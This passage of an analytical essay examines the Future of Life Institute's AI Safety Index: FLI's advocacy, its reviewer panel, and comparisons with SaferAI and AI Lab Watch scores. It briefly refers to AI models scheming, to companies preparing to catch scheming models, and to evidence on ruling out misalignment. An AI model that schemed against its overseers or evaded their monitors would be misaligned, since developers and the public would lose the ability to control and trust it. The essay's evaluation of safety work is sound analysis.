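FLI also organized the Superintelligence Statement of October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reports that more than 700 people had signed it by the day of its launch. Russell and Bengio were among them.

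Russell argued that the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, because it only required adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say might cause human extinction. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a later-dated copy of the launch announcement, quotes him. His distinction is fair. The statement does not ask for a number, and a scientific consensus could rest on other evidence. But anyone who wants development to stop until such a consensus exists will probably think poorly of a company that keeps developing the technology, however good its research.

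The same announcement shows how FLI can stretch the evidence in its advocacy. Tegmark said that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. FLI's poll had found that 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development, but a person could want regulation and still want American companies to build superintelligence first. The more relevant result was that 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

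FLI then made the statement part of the Index. One of the ten indicators in the information sharing domain records whether a company has endorsed it. A company can thus improve its evidence by supporting the campaign of the organization that grades it, which is a poor arrangement even if the effect is small. For a reviewer who weighted the ten indicators equally, this one would account for a sixtieth of the overall score. Going from an F to an A on it would add less than 0.07 points. (OpenAI missed a C+ in Summer 2026 by 0.02, so even this could matter.)

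Agreeing with FLI does not seem to have earned any company a good grade, though. The head of Z.ai signed a call for such a ban in 2025, and in Summer 2026 the company got a D for information sharing and an F for existential safety.

FLI kept campaigning while the reviewers worked. It had started a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and it sent the reviewers their grading sheets on June 3. On June 8 it warned in a public statement about Anthropic that "we are approaching a runaway to superintelligence." *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that when the grades came out in July, Tegmark said voluntary commitments "were never going to be enough" and called for binding standards on everyone. High grades would have weakened the case for binding standards, so FLI has a political interest in low grades.

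The most practical concern is how FLI's staff describe the evidence. They left out one of the two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay its models, and they quoted OpenAI's warning that it may adjust its requirements but omitted the conditions attached to it. Both omissions made the companies look worse. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering, went further in her interview with Krishan, saying that Anthropic will only consider a pause if its competitors do the same. In fact, Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead, whether or not its competitors pause. A reviewer who relied on FLI's summary would have graded a weaker promise than the one Anthropic made.

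### The case for the reviewers

FLI publishes its sheets with the grades and includes links to the original documents, so reviewers and outsiders can check the summaries and more easily detect and correct a slanted one. FLI also invites each company to answer a survey and passes the answers on to the reviewers. It summarizes Chinese law for them so that they do not judge Chinese companies by American and European habits of disclosure.

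The Summer 2026 panel was more varied than a group of Russell's allies would be. Krueger, Maharaj, Russell and Sharon Li of the University of Wisconsin–Madison work on machine learning. Robert Trager of Oxford studies international governance and diplomacy, Yi Zeng heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. FLI has not disclosed whether only the technical members graded existential safety. If so, the panel's variety is weaker evidence that the judges had not settled the answer in advance.

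FLI says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Holding an opinion is not a financial conflict. An OpenAI employee would have money at stake in OpenAI's grade, while Russell gains no money if the company gets an F. An F might make his judgment look better, since he has predicted that the approach will fail, but a rule against reviewers with published opinions would exclude most people who know the subject. The biographies in the report don't say who funds the reviewers' research, which would be useful to know, especially because FLI itself gives grants.

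The judges are also not alone in believing that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Krueger initiated the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. These companies have little reason to complain that a reviewer takes the danger seriously, but they could still object to his view of what counts as a good response.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) concedes that "panelists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments." One way to gauge how much is to compare the panel's results with those of assessors FLI did not choose. Two scorecards, SaferAI's study of safety frameworks and Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, are detailed enough for this comparison.

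### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues published their SaferAI study in December 2025, the same month as FLI's Winter 2025 edition. They scored only companies' safety frameworks, not other material such as research papers and model cards. They sorted their 65 criteria into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. A bare mention of a practice earned 10 percent, a moderately detailed account with important gaps earned 50 percent, and an exemplary account earned 100 percent. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider."

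Two researchers did SaferAI's first scoring and two others checked it. SaferAI also published a reason for each of its 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can see exactly which sentence lost it marks, something FLI's readers cannot do.

Two of the criteria are close to FLI's column for quantitative bounds, though none is identical to it. The first is whether a company states the risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity. No company scored above 10 percent on it. Google DeepMind had explicitly declined to set such a limit for misalignment, because it considered its danger levels for that risk exploratory. The second is whether a company justifies its claim that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below the limit. Google DeepMind scored highest on this criterion, at 50 percent, because it explained how its security levels relate to particular threats. Nine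 of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less.

Both criteria are in the group on analyzing risks. Without that group, Anthropic's overall score would rise only from 34 to 39 percent and OpenAI's from 33 to 35, and the median of the 12 companies would go from 18 to 19. Scores on governance, which depend on things like audits and who makes decisions, are not much better, with Anthropic leading at 49 percent and a median of 20. The demand for numbers therefore explains very little of SaferAI's harshness.

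SaferAI sets a high standard in other ways. It calls its criteria an "aspirational benchmark" and accepts that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. Its scores, like FLI's, measure distance from an ideal more than they measure effort.

### AI Lab Watch's scores

Stein-Perlman's scorecard covers a wider range of behavior but depends mostly on one person's judgment. He collected public information on seven companies, scored them in seven categories, and weighted each category by its importance and by how informative the evidence was. Risk assessment counted for 27 percent, preventing scheming for 21 percent, and boosting safety research for 14 percent. Protection against misuse, security, information sharing and planning made up the rest.

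AI Lab Watch (2025) does not ask for a numerical limit on risk in any of its category descriptions. For scheming, it asks companies either to prevent it reliably or to prepare both to catch some schemers and to deploy possibly scheming models safely. The scores as of July 13, 2025, were still very low. Google DeepMind led the scheming category with 8 percent, followed by Anthropic with 3 percent and the other five companies with 2 percent each. For planning, which covers the possibility that dangerous abilities arrive soon and safety is difficult, Google DeepMind got 26 percent, Anthropic 14 percent and OpenAI 0 percent.

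Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. One reader asked what a score of 37 percent would mean. Stein-Perlman defended the numbers as much better than nothing, and they make comparison possible. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so it can't be used to check the Summer 2026 grades directly.

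### How the rankings compare

The table shows each scorecard beside the most comparable results from the Index. The percentages in the last column are FLI's existential safety scores divided by 4.0, the value of an A.

| Company | SaferAI, December 2025 | Index, safety frameworks, Winter 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Index, existential safety, Summer 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | 27% | 1.00 (25%) |
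| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 17% | 0.67 (17%) |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | 21% | 0.77 (19%) |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | 5% | 0.33 (8%) |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | 3% | 0.23 (6%) |
| DeepSeek | – | F | 1% | 0 (0%) |

AI Lab Watch and FLI's existential safety scores put the six companies in the same order. Six companies can be ranked in 720 ways, so this is very unlikely to be luck. The percentages are also close, with the largest gap about three points, for Meta. This matters less than the matching order, because a quarter of an A need not equal 25 percent on Stein-Perlman's scale.

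SaferAI agrees less closely with the Index. It puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while FLI's reviewers graded Google DeepMind's framework much higher than Meta's. Stelling and colleagues say that Meta's policy at the time described concrete threat scenarios and made firmer commitments on monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relied more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary." Reviewers looking for binding commitments will prefer Meta's framework, though those looking for signs of expertise may prefer Google DeepMind's.

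SaferAI also graded more strictly than the Index's panel. A C+ from the panel is worth 2.3 points, or 58 percent of an A, and the three companies that received one scored between 20 and 34 percent with SaferAI. The two scales differ, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is hard to reconcile with a panel determined to give bad grades. The panel graded existential safety most harshly, and AI Lab Watch was about as harsh there.

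### How independent the assessors are

The Index draws on both scorecards. FLI's reviewers see SaferAI's indicators and evidence when they grade safety frameworks, so any agreement between the Index and SaferAI is partly due to this shared material. When grading existential safety, the reviewers see Stein-Perlman's list of safety research.

The shared list does not explain the whole match with AI Lab Watch. Removing his research category and scaling up the other weights leaves Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in the same places, with 21, 15 and 14 percent. DeepSeek stays last, and only Meta and xAI change places.

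The list matters much more in the part of AI Lab Watch closest to FLI's existential safety domain. If we count only AI Lab Watch's categories for scheming, safety research and planning, and keep their original relative weights, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tie at 27 percent, while OpenAI gets 14 percent and Meta 11. Without the research category, Google DeepMind drops to 12 percent and Anthropic to 5, while OpenAI, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek all get 2.

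On this evidence, OpenAI's lead over Meta came entirely from publishing research and supporting outside researchers. A year later, FLI's reviewers gave the same reason for scoring the three leaders above the rest. That reason may well be correct, but the two assessors did not reach it independently, because they counted largely the same papers.

SaferAI also has its own conflict of interest. It helped G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, then ranked that framework third of 12, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. SaferAI discloses this. A company that takes SaferAI's advice will naturally do well on SaferAI's criteria, whether or not the advice is good.

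The comparison answers one part of the charge against FLI by showing that low marks do not depend on its demand for quantitative bounds. AI Lab Watch gave low marks without such a demand, and SaferAI's scores barely change without the group that contains the nearest equivalents to it. If FLI deleted the column, most assessors of this kind would probably still find the companies' plans for superintelligence weak.

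But these assessors have much in common. Stein-Perlman says on his site that he worries powerful AI will cause an existential catastrophe. SaferAI assumes that AI companies should offer assurances like those in aviation and nuclear power. Both, like FLI, judge companies mainly by what they publish, so all three would miss the same private work. METR has seen some of Anthropic's private evidence and also found it inadequate for ruling out misalignment, but METR's staff work on the same dangers and may share many assumptions with the others.

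An assessor who thought extreme risks were unlikely would be a better check on those assumptions. That assessor might refuse to grade existential safety, or consider the leading companies' research agendas more than enough for a danger that may never arise. The grades would be much more convincing if a skeptic read the same evidence and also called the plans weak, given what the companies themselves say about the risk.

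FLI could also test its panel directly by adding a fictional company to the grading sheets. The company would have a detailed strategy approved by its leaders, working monitors and firm rules for halting, but no quantitative bound. If reviewers gave it a B, the real companies would know that a good grade was achievable. If reviewers gave it a D, the Ds given to real companies would be poor evidence of anything those companies had failed to do.
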